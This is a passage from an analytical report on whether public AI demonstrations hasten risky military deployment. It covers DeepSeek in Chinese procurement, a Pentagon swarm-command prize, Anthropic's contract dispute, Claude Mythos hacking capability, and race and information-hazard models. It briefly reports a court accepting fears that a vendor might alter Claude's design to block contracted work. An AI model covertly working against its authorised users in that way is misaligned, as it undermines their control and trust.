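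Some of the requests became contracts, and private companies won most of them. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which makes computers mainly with chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Like the notices in CSET's wider study, these records leave out secret programs and don't show whether troops use the systems. McFaul and Bresnick also argue for tighter limits on chip sales to China, which gives them a reason to select striking examples.

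Chinese military researchers also have doubts about DeepSeek. Writers at an army academy considered its R1 model too large for small autonomous vehicles, and critics warned that another DeepSeek model sometimes gave unstable advice, such as choosing targets too aggressively. Researchers also noted that performance varied when networks were under stress and that many tests were too small to prove much. Cheung and Lau call the military's adoption of DeepSeek "nascent," even though influential weapons designers support it.

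The notices are the clearest case so far of buyers naming a public demonstration. These units wrote DeepSeek into descriptions of what they wanted to buy, whereas the Joint Staff Department mentioned AlphaGo in a commentary. But the interest was not entirely new, since Chinese military researchers had adapted an open model from the American company Meta by 2024. Without R1, some of these buyers would probably have asked for Qwen, which was also free to download. DeepSeek's release therefore strongly affected which model they chose and probably led some to buy sooner. Politics helped too, because a successful Chinese model let officers pursue AI without depending on an American one.

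### A contest to command swarms in plain language

On January 13, 2026, the Pentagon launched a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken or written intent into instructions for a whole fleet of vehicles, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Companies had 12 days to apply. Those selected would work through increasingly difficult stages, and any that failed a stage would drop out. Unlike the winners of the desert races, successful companies could move straight to follow-on contracts.

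In such a system, one program typically turns speech into text. A language model then converts the text into a structured order that specifies the vehicles, the place, the time and any limits. Planning software assigns the routes, and each vehicle's software steers it. The language model therefore doesn't have to react quickly, but it does have to interpret orders correctly. If it misread one order in 100, it would have a 37 percent chance of getting 100 orders in a row right (0.99¹⁰⁰). A commander would need to see the model's interpretation before the vehicles acted on it.

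Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the director of DAWG, said people should be able to command machines in plain language instead of through menus, and that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. The Defense Innovation Unit does not mention ChatGPT in its announcement, but millions of people had by then given a computer instructions in ordinary sentences, so the idea needed little explanation.

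Most of what is publicly known about the entrants comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. Musk's SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI took part in the whole project, according to The Decoder, though Reuters could not confirm that they were competing. OpenAI only translated voice commands into digital instructions and did not operate drones or control weapons, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Provides Voice Command AI for Pentagon Drone Swarm Competition* (2026). A mistranslated command could still send an armed drone to the wrong place, so that limit may matter less than it appears to.

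Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest on February 11, after its proposal had passed the first selection. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Anthropic also submitted a proposal, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). At the time, the company was arguing with the Pentagon over how much of the military's work Claude could do.

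### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Claude was the first of these companies' models to become deeply embedded in the Pentagon's classified work. Intelligence analysts used it through Maven Smart System. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still banned two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

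Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses a court opinion to describe what happened next. On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*, 2026). On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, which let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for the department. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

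In a statement on February 26, Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might someday be important for defense. His main argument against them was that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon said it did not want AI weapons that operated without human involvement, but it objected that a supplier should not be able to forbid a lawful use of software the armed forces had bought.

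The disagreement was therefore over who should set the limit. Because Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons, a promise to obey the law would have given Anthropic little assurance that Claude would never control one. But Anthropic's terms would have let a private company block a weapon that senior officials had reviewed and approved. A military planning an operation has good reason to avoid software whose maker might object to its use.

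Two federal courts have reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, because the Pentagon relied on two separate laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California called one designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*) and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude but not use the label to punish Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms and criticizing it.

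On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the contract allowed, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026) wrote that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

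The administration has not fully agreed on the ban. Curi's *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026) reported that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed it in early September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Emil Michael said on September 10, about a week after the 180 days ran out, that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other models. In October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

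Michael, who helped lead the Pentagon's side of the dispute, told Vincent that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster, which outsiders can't check. But he also said that relying on one company's model, whoever made it, had been a mistake. The Pentagon's ability to replace Claude in about seven months suggests that it wanted this type of software more than any particular release. One company's refusal may therefore do little to reduce demand while competitors are willing to supply a similar product.

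### Claude Mythos and the government's response

In April 2026, a month after the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model was much better at hacking than earlier models and restricted access for that reason. Selected organizations could use it through Project Glasswing to secure their software. The same skill can help an engineer repair a flaw or a criminal exploit it, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have the model first.

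Unlike ChatGPT, Mythos Preview was not available to most of the officers who heard about it, so outsiders had to judge claims about it largely without using it. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and assessed finding flaws in a program separately from exploiting them. Exploiting a flaw means writing an attack that makes the program do something its owner does not want. Epoch found a real jump in exploitation, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding flaws.

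If other companies kept to the trend, one of their models should have reached a similar level by about November. Restricting Mythos Preview could therefore give defenders some months to prepare, but probably not years. Green and Long's theory of when states reveal secret weapons helps explain why Anthropic announced the model. States hide weapons partly to avoid prompting countermeasures. Anthropic wanted countermeasures, in the form of repaired software, so it had more reason to keep the model from attackers than to keep its capability secret.

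Access was tightly restricted only for a short time. On June 9, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on July 1.

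The government also sought earlier access to new models. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework in which companies would let the government examine their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not require licensing, but OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these measures amount to licensing in practice. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

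This sequence suggests that claims about hacking helped produce state control, which none of the earlier demonstrations did. The link is uncertain because the Commerce Department acted two months after the April announcement and three days after a much wider release. The government's ongoing dispute with Anthropic may also have influenced how forcefully it acted. Other AI companies were also improving their models' hacking skills, so officials might have wanted early access even if Anthropic had said nothing.

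The evidence for military demand is thinner. Officials with early access can test a model without buying it, and military hackers would probably keep any purchases secret. American interest in automated hacking was also well established. DARPA held a contest in 2016 for programs that found, exploited and repaired software flaws by themselves, and a second contest, which relied on language models, ended in August 2025.

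### How much the releases changed

ChatGPT is stronger evidence of a demonstration effect than any staged event before it. OpenAI had sold programmers access to similar models since 2020, and the Pentagon had not responded with a task force or a department-wide tool. The technology improved in the meantime, but the biggest change in November 2022 was that anyone could use it through a simple chat page. Within a year the Pentagon had a task force, within three years it had contracts, and soon after that it opened a website for its whole workforce, where ChatGPT is available under its own name.

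Other causes became more important later. Models improved quickly, companies that had once avoided military work began to seek it, and Hegseth made AI a priority. Fear of China gave officials a reason to hurry. Even without ChatGPT, the Pentagon would almost certainly be using language models by 2026, since Google and others were developing them too, but it might have started a year or two later.

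The open release of DeepSeek's R1 had the fastest visible effect, as a military unit issued a request in about two months. That speed depended as much on the buyer's ability to download the model as on the publicity. A company that sells access through its own servers can refuse a customer or cut one off, but DeepSeek could not have stopped the unit in Anhui from using R1.

So far, the best-documented military uses of language models are writing documents and sorting intelligence. For autonomous systems, the public evidence consists mostly of a Chinese notice without a published date and an American prize contest. Both concern commanding many vehicles at once, which is a real military problem. Neither shows that a language model can do this reliably while an enemy is jamming the radios, and neither does a good experience with ChatGPT in office work.

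## Do public demonstrations speed up risky deployment?

Most systems shown in famous demonstrations took many years to reach troops, and some never did. The table lists the first contract and the first use that followed each event, whether or not the event caused them. It also includes the war in Ukraine for comparison.

| Demonstration | Did demand come first? | First contract afterward | First fielding | Outcome by December 2026 |
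|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert races, 2004–07 | Yes | By 2021, truck kits for testing | None yet; Marine vehicles due in early 2027 | Army canceled its own navigation system in 2011 |
| X-47B carrier landing, July 2013 | Yes | 2018, tanker development | Expected in 2029 | Planned strike drone became a tanker |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Partly | None traceable to the match | Unknown | Many small Chinese software projects years later |
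| Sea Hunter trials, 2016 | Unclear | Sister ship for experiments; 30 ships in 2026 | 2026, sister ship sailed with a carrier group | Navy still working out the mission |
| Perdix swarm, October 2016 | Research only | None public | None | No large order |
| Simulated dogfight, August 2020 | Partly | January 2024, wingman designs | None yet | Production contracts in June 2026 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | No | June 2025, OpenAI | December 2025, with Google's model | Chatbots for the whole Pentagon workforce |
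| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Partly | Requests from March 2025, some of which led to contracts | Unknown | Chinese units asked for it by name |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Yes | None public | Unknown | Government sought earlier access to new models |
| War in Ukraine, from February 2022 | Little | After August 2023, Replicator | By August 2025, hundreds of drones | Competitions with large orders attached |

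No vehicle, aircraft or ship in the table has entered regular service within ten years of a staged demonstration. Chatbots took three years, and the first Replicator drones arrived about three and a half years after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Army canceled its navigation system four years after the last race, and the Pentagon replaced its planned strike drone with a tanker less than three years after the X-47B's landing.

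A program can wait years for money and then rush its final tests, so long delays don't rule out haste. The Air Force awarded production contracts for the drone wingmen almost six years after the simulated dogfight, but it did so four months early, with flight tests unfinished. The table also covers only well-known events, so it may miss little-noticed demonstrations that led to quick purchases.

### The argument for early fielding

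The worry that publicity leads to risky deployment rests on a short argument:

1. A public demonstration raises military demand for a system.
2. It makes the system look readier than it is.
3. Buyers do not fully correct for this.
4. They therefore field the system before tests show that it is reliable, or with too little human control.

Public demonstrations make deployment riskier only if the enthusiasm they create leads a force to reduce testing or human control. A force that wants a system more may instead order more of it, or pay for more tests, without fielding it any sooner.

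Demand rose most clearly after ChatGPT, DeepSeek's R1 and the war in Ukraine. The US armed services already had plans or research projects for driverless vehicles, carrier drones and drone wingmen before the famous demonstrations of these systems, and no large publicly announced order followed the Perdix video. Staged demonstrations therefore seem to create less demand than usable products or wars.

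A public failure gives officers reason to wait, but in the American cases the delays were short. After the drone boat accidents of 2025, the Pentagon paused one software contract, but the companies that built the boats soon won more work. A prototype wingman crashed in April 2026, and the Air Force awarded production contracts about ten weeks later. Engineers had corrected the autopilot fault by then, so a short delay may have been reasonable.

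Demonstrations tend to exaggerate readiness. The dogfighting software knew its opponent's exact position, the Perdix drones faced no enemy, and the Army heated the target in its 1984 missile test. Organizers can reduce the problem by disclosing such conditions, as DARPA did for its simulator. But officials also overestimate technology that has never had a large audience. The Pentagon's rapid route for buying weapons, the middle tier of acquisition, lets programs skip some of the usual steps, with the goal of finishing within five years. Of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). GAO mostly reviews missiles, satellites, ships and crewed aircraft, few of which were funded because of a public contest.

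### Whether buyers correct for exaggeration

The strongest reply to the argument is that procurement filters out weak systems. The Army canceled the navigation system even after its contractor demonstrated it on nine vehicles. Congress will not let the Navy accept its new robot ships until their engines and electrical systems have run for 30 days without repair. Operational testing has also stopped weapons already in production. In 1985 the Pentagon canceled the Sergeant York, an Army antiaircraft gun, after it performed badly in live tests.

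When officials do overestimate a technology, the weapon usually arrives late. In June 2025, GAO reviewed seven rapid programs that had begun with immature technology and found that none was ready for production or fielding when it ended, so the immature technology had not reached troops. A year later, GAO reported that the most expensive conventional programs were taking more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability.

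The Army bought nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets that do not meet soldiers' needs, according to GAO (2026). The headset is not an autonomous system, but the purchase shows that the military can place a large order before it has evidence that the product works. The Army's cancellation of its navigation system is also weaker evidence that testing stops bad purchases than it seems, because the Army probably cancelled it mainly for lack of a requirement, not because of a poor test result.

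### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

The Pentagon's weapons testing office has also lost many of its staff. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to judge independently whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut any work not required by law. The order reduced its civilian positions from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

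GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 45 positions in January 2026, so the office has recovered slightly. The teams for air, naval and land warfare, which cover the fields where the services are buying uncrewed wingmen, ships and vehicles, fell from 48 positions to 14, then rose to 19. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, though some programs were removed for ordinary reasons, such as being cancelled or merged.

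The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programs, some outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls." One of the gaps was in electronic warfare, which matters especially for drones because jamming is a major reason they fail in Ukraine. GAO reported that staff also feared the services could use the rapid route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to watch such programs more closely.

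Even before the cuts, the office's testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against emerging technologies such as AI, according to its annual review (Bertuca, 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*).

These findings show a loss of oversight, but not that a flawed autonomous weapon reached troops as a result, and most of the programs involved are not autonomous. Publicity is also unlikely to have caused the cuts. Hegseth justified them as a way to remove redundant work, save $300 million a year and get weapons to troops faster.

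### Publicity, war and deadlines

The drone wingmen are the most important current case of buying before testing is complete. General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, said the program was following "the same detailed approach used in every other aircraft developmental test program," according to ASDNews' *CCA Program Progresses Through Deliberate Weapons Integration* (2026). He was describing flights with inert weapons, which engineers use to check that an aircraft can carry and release weapons safely. But careful flight tests don't rule out an early production decision, and the Air Force ordered the aircraft a year before it expects to choose the main software supplier.

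The Air Force owns a standard interface that should let any approved company's software run on either aircraft. The defense blog post *The Loyal Wingman Arrives* (2026) points out that nobody has yet shown that software can be swapped this easily across a working fleet. If the interface doesn't work as well as expected, the Air Force may have to pay for changes to aircraft it has already bought. Deployment becomes risky only if the Air Force then sends those aircraft to operational squadrons before the changes are made.

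The dogfight's publicity probably does not explain the early order, because the Air Force also orders ordinary aircraft before testing is finished. In April 2026 it decided to start producing the T-7, a training jet with a pilot aboard, although most of the development testing will not end until April 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026). The T-7 had no televised contest and no autonomous software. An old habit of overlapping production with testing, along with fear of a war with China, better explains both decisions.

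War has a clearer record of rushing deployment than public demonstrations do. During the campaigns in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought drones quickly to meet urgent requests from commanders, before all the problems were solved. It later blamed this approach for a fleet of uncrewed systems that mostly could not work with one another, according to Defense Daily's *More Interoperability Needed In Unmanned Systems, Pentagon Says*. Buying them may still have been the right choice, since a drone that cannot share data with others can save lives immediately.

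Political deadlines have had less effect than their critics feared. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) cited Replicator's plan to deploy thousands of systems within 18 to 24 months as a sign of how fast autonomous weapons were coming. The Pentagon delivered hundreds in that time. It also had few uncrewed ground vehicles when the 2015 deadline for them passed. GAO, by contrast, worries that the Navy may fail to meet the fleet's urgent needs because it is too slow to field robotic systems.

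ChatGPT is the case that best fits the whole argument. Its release raised demand, its fluent answers could hide mistakes, and some Space Force staff were apparently using such tools before anyone had approved them. But this was office software, and the Space Force stopped its use within a year of the release. There is no comparable public case of a demonstration leading a force to field an autonomous weapon early.

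Less publicity would not necessarily make weapons safer, because secret programs can carry the same risks with fewer outsiders able to notice them. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program in closed cities, and anthrax that escaped from one of its laboratories killed people in Sverdlovsk. The public still does not know how often the X-62A won its dogfights. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that makers and governments are often vague about how much autonomy a weapon has, and that poor battlefield performance is harder to see when few soldiers are present. They recommend detailed public reports on what such weapons can do and how they have performed. The cuts to DOT&E make this problem worse, because the office also lost some of the secure workspace it needs to oversee classified programs.

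### A race between two teams

A demonstration can also make a rival hurry, even if the country that staged it buys nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this danger, in which teams race to build the first very powerful AI. The paper states that the model could also apply to other technological races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

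Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

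Suppose two teams compete, with e = 1 and μ = 2. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and Team B has 1.2. If both capabilities are public, B loses nothing by giving up safety completely, which would bring its score to 1.2. A must stay just ahead, so its safety level can be only about 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

If each team knows only its own capability, each does best by setting safety at half its capability. A then chooses 0.75 and still wins, and the chance of disaster falls to 25 percent. But if B's capability were only 0.4, public knowledge would help. A would know that B could not catch up, so it could choose full safety.

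| Two-team example | Chance of disaster if capabilities are private | Chance of disaster if capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
| A has 1.5, B has 1.2 | 25% | 70% |
| A has 1.5, B has 0.4 | 25% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety in this example, because cutting corners is too unlikely to change the result. The model therefore implies that demonstrations may increase the danger by giving accurate information about each team's capability. But Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and the range of capabilities is narrow.

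### When a small lead does not decide the race

Armstrong's model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and luck plays a part as well. If one state's score is ahead by D, its chance of winning is

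1 / (1 + exp(−mD)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.3, the leading state wins 57 percent of the time if m is 1, 86 percent if m is 6, and more than 99 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong's model.

When capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut corners on safety to get ahead. The second effect is stronger only in highly decisive races. In one set of calculations, with a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information was riskier than private information when m, the measure of decisiveness, was above 6 and safer when it was below 6. In less decisive races, a state gains little by sacrificing safety because luck will probably settle the outcome anyway. Across the models, states are safest, or at least no worse off, when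 they do not know even their own capabilities, but no government can count on that ignorance.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use historical cases to illustrate these effects. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about long-range missiles they did not have. American officials thought the United States was behind and built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, in contrast, was a real demonstration by a close competitor. The United States sped up its satellite program, failed in its first launch attempt in December 1957 and reached orbit the next month. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a similar race. The cases show that each reaction is possible, but they do not test the model because the researchers chose them to illustrate it.

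The race for autonomous weapons does not look very decisive so far. A slightly better drone does not assure victory, and armies take years to adopt the weapons they see. On this model, accurate information about such weapons should usually make the competition safer, but demonstrations rarely provide it. In both models, public knowledge means knowing a rival's true capability, while a staged event shows how a machine performs under favorable conditions. A rival that assumes this performance is typical may overestimate the other side, as American officials did with Soviet missiles.

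Both models also treat a disaster as equally bad for everyone. But an unreliable drone is more likely to harm its owner's troops or nearby civilians than to harm the rival state, which gives the owner a stronger reason for caution. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support for this, as its participants made fewer unsafe choices when the risk to themselves was high. Some still took the risk because caution put them at a competitive disadvantage, and their position in the race affected their choices. A laboratory game is weak evidence about defense ministries, but it suggests that a rival's demonstration could be most dangerous when it convinces a ministry that it is behind.

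Transparency may also help competitors keep an agreement to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms that can either race ahead of a slowly rising safety threshold or stay within it. Restraint was harder to sustain when the firms could hide new capabilities until deployment. When firms compete over time, one that sees its competitor race ahead can respond, and this threat gives both a reason to hold back. Armstrong's model does not include this threat, because each team makes a single choice and cannot respond to a rival.

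### How states react to revealed weapons

There is little direct evidence on whether real governments respond to displays by cutting corners. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a December 2024 CSIS study by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, examines when a state should reveal a secret weapon during a crisis. It uses a mathematical model of two states, an aggressor and a defender, with case examples from earlier research. It does not include a survey, a sample of crises or an estimate of how often a display works.

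The study identifies three situations in which revealing a weapon makes sense. A much stronger state can reveal one instead of making a threatening deployment, provided the rival notices and revises its view of the balance of power. A state facing an equally strong rival can do so to discourage a reckless gamble. A state whose forces have done badly in another war can use the reveal to try to restore its reputation.

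The third situation is the most relevant to buyers. Jensen and colleagues expected Russia to show off new weapons more than the United States in the coming years, because its forces had performed poorly in Ukraine. A rival that rushed to match such a display could be reacting to a sign of weakness. The researchers also warn that intelligence agencies lean toward worst-case estimates and that political factions promote threat reports that support what they already want. If so, governments may correct even less for exaggeration in a rival's demonstrations than in those of their own contractors, whose machines they can inspect.

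In their paper on smaller wars, Kempkey and colleagues examine how combat affects rivals. They consider it close to certain that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. Ukraine's Avengers software, for example, scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share lessons from the battlefield. As drones proved effective, other militaries moved money into autonomous systems and defenses against them.

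The paper expresses much less confidence that this competition makes a war between great powers more likely, calling the effect plausible but possibly modest. Cheap drones may favor the defender, which would make attacking less attractive. Military spending on AI may also be too low, and the technology too general, to count as an arms race, and arms races do not reliably lead to war. The paper also acknowledges that much of the current investment in autonomous systems may have little to do with any particular conflict.

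Kempkey and colleagues also discuss hasty deployment directly, in the most speculative part of their paper. Armies at war are short of time and people, so they may accept a less controllable AI system if safety measures would slow it down or limit what it can do. The authors call this plausible but highly conditional, because it depends on how much capability an army would have to give up for safety and on whether the pressure of war outweighs commanders' usual preference for weapons that behave predictably.

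## How AI labs should weigh military demand when they publish results

An AI lab chooses what to publish about its own systems, when, and in what form. These choices affect what military buyers learn, though the lab has no say in how thoroughly an army tests a weapon. A lab that wants to take military interest into account has to work out what a release would reveal and to whom.

### What a release gives away

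Outsiders can learn from a release that something is possible, how to do it, and that it deserves attention. An army that doubts a machine can work learns most from proof that it does. Technical details are most useful to an army that has engineers but no method. An army with many competing proposals may mainly need a hint about which to fund.

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), draws similar distinctions. An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable developer can work out. Bostrom notes that the "mere demonstration" that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can encourage others to attempt it.

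An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea, even one that is already public. An adversary can explore only a few of the countless ways to do harm, so a hint about the promising ones saves a lot of searching. AlphaGo fits this description because it drew Chinese officers' attention to software for commanders, an idea already in print. Bostrom also describes an evocation hazard, in which a vivid presentation provokes reactions that a dry account of the same facts would not. A dogfight with studio commentators is more likely to provoke such reactions than a table of results.

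| Format | That it is possible | How to do it | That it deserves attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live contest | Good evidence, but only under the contest's rules | Very little | A great deal, since there is a date, an audience and a winner |
| Paper | Good evidence if the authors report failures | The method, and a way to copy it if they attach code | Little outside the field, unless the press takes it up |
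| Video | Weak evidence, because the makers can pick the best take | Almost nothing | A great deal, in a form that is easy to pass on |
| Open model weights | The best evidence, because anyone can test the system | A working copy, but not the training method | Anything from almost none to a worldwide event, as with DeepSeek's R1 |

Bostrom deliberately leaves out harm from false information, but a lab has to consider misleading impressions as well as accurate ones, because staged displays often make a machine look more ready than it is.

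### Reasons to hold back

The simplest reason for restraint is that a lab can publish withheld work later, but it can't recall model weights once others have downloaded them. A delay also gives defenders time to prepare.

Bostrom argues that a country far ahead in military technology may lose by advancing quickly, because rivals copy its inventions and both sides arrive sooner at more destructive weapons. Some inventions also help rivals more than the inventor. Bostrom suggests that the United States might avoid developing weapons that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, because it is unusually dependent on electronics. Cheap drone fleets may be similar, since they threaten the expensive ships and aircraft on which American power depends. An American lab that publicly showed how to coordinate such fleets could weaken its own country's position without selling anything to a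 rival.

A public demonstration can also lead a rival to rush its own development. In some models of technology races, states cut corners on safety when they learn that they are close competitors.

### Reasons to show

Voters and lawmakers need evidence about a technology before they can decide how the military should use it. Military buyers can ask for private briefings, so withholding results from the public doesn't necessarily keep them from the military. If a lab shows a system only to defense officials, those officials will know more about it than the legislators who are supposed to oversee any purchase.

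Defenders also need public evidence of what autonomous systems can do. A port authority won't pay for protection against drone boats until it believes they are a threat. Arms control requires shared facts too, because governments can't agree on limits or check compliance when they dispute what the weapons can do. Published error rates for target recognition, for instance, would give negotiators better evidence than promotional videos.

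Secrecy also gains little if rivals find out anyway. Clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after the government tried to ban it.

The argument for publishing because others soon will is weaker than it looks, since every lab can make it about every other lab. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) recommend that researchers set it aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

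### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe, then at Oxford, examined when publishing research makes misuse more likely. Publication helps attackers who can use the knowledge but would not have obtained it otherwise. The most capable attackers can make the discovery themselves, and the least capable can't apply it, so publication makes the most difference to those in between. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone."

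Which groups a publication helps depends on what the lab releases. A scientific insight helps skilled groups that had narrowly missed it. Code helps less skilled groups, because skilled ones could write their own from the paper. Model weights help groups that can't afford the computing power for training.

Defenders also benefit from publication if an affordable remedy exists and can spread quickly. Software flaws usually meet this condition because a programmer can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet. Physical defenses are harder to improve. When Shevlane and Dafoe were writing, airports and oil facilities had no cheap, effective protection against drones, which can approach many points from many directions. Publication helps defenders even less with nuclear weapons, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help an engineer design a better bunker.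 Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

This argument fits weapons poorly in some respects. It separates attackers from defenders, but an army is usually both, and the same swarm can attack a ship or guard a harbor. Shevlane and Dafoe also limit their analysis to deliberate misuse and exclude wider effects such as military instability. Most military buyers act lawfully, and the main worries about them are that they will provoke a rival or field a system too early. Their short appendix on careless users is more relevant to early fielding. They suggest that when the danger comes from a defect in the technology, a lab could delay publication until researchers have fixed it.

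The framework also gives too little weight to attention. A major power's engineers may be well above the Goldilocks zone, already able to build a system, and still not start until a public display persuades a general to ask for it. A spectacular event with no technical content may influence such a buyer more than a detailed paper.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released the model in stages in 2019. It published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, in February. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. In the meantime, four research organizations studied misuse, bias and ways to detect the model's writing.

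*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports minimal evidence of misuse. OpenAI's monitors saw people discussing misuse in online forums, which the researchers attributed to media attention after the first announcement. These discussions had declined by mid-May, and the participants showed little technical understanding. This is unusually direct evidence of an attention hazard, though a mild one. The press coverage was partly about OpenAI's decision to withhold the model, so that decision may have produced some of the interest.

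Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, and they expected staged release to affect mainly attackers with low or moderate skills. Well-funded state groups were also the hardest to observe. A lab that hopes to slow a major military should therefore expect less from a staged release than a lab worried about spammers.

OpenAI also could not decide alone when a model like GPT-2 would become public. Students at Brown University built and published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing after talking with other researchers. OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far other groups had got. It recommended better communication between labs, shared risk analysis, and clearer ways to weigh harms against benefits.

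The lack of misuse doesn't prove that the staging worked, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to cause much harm. A leak can also end a staged release early. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

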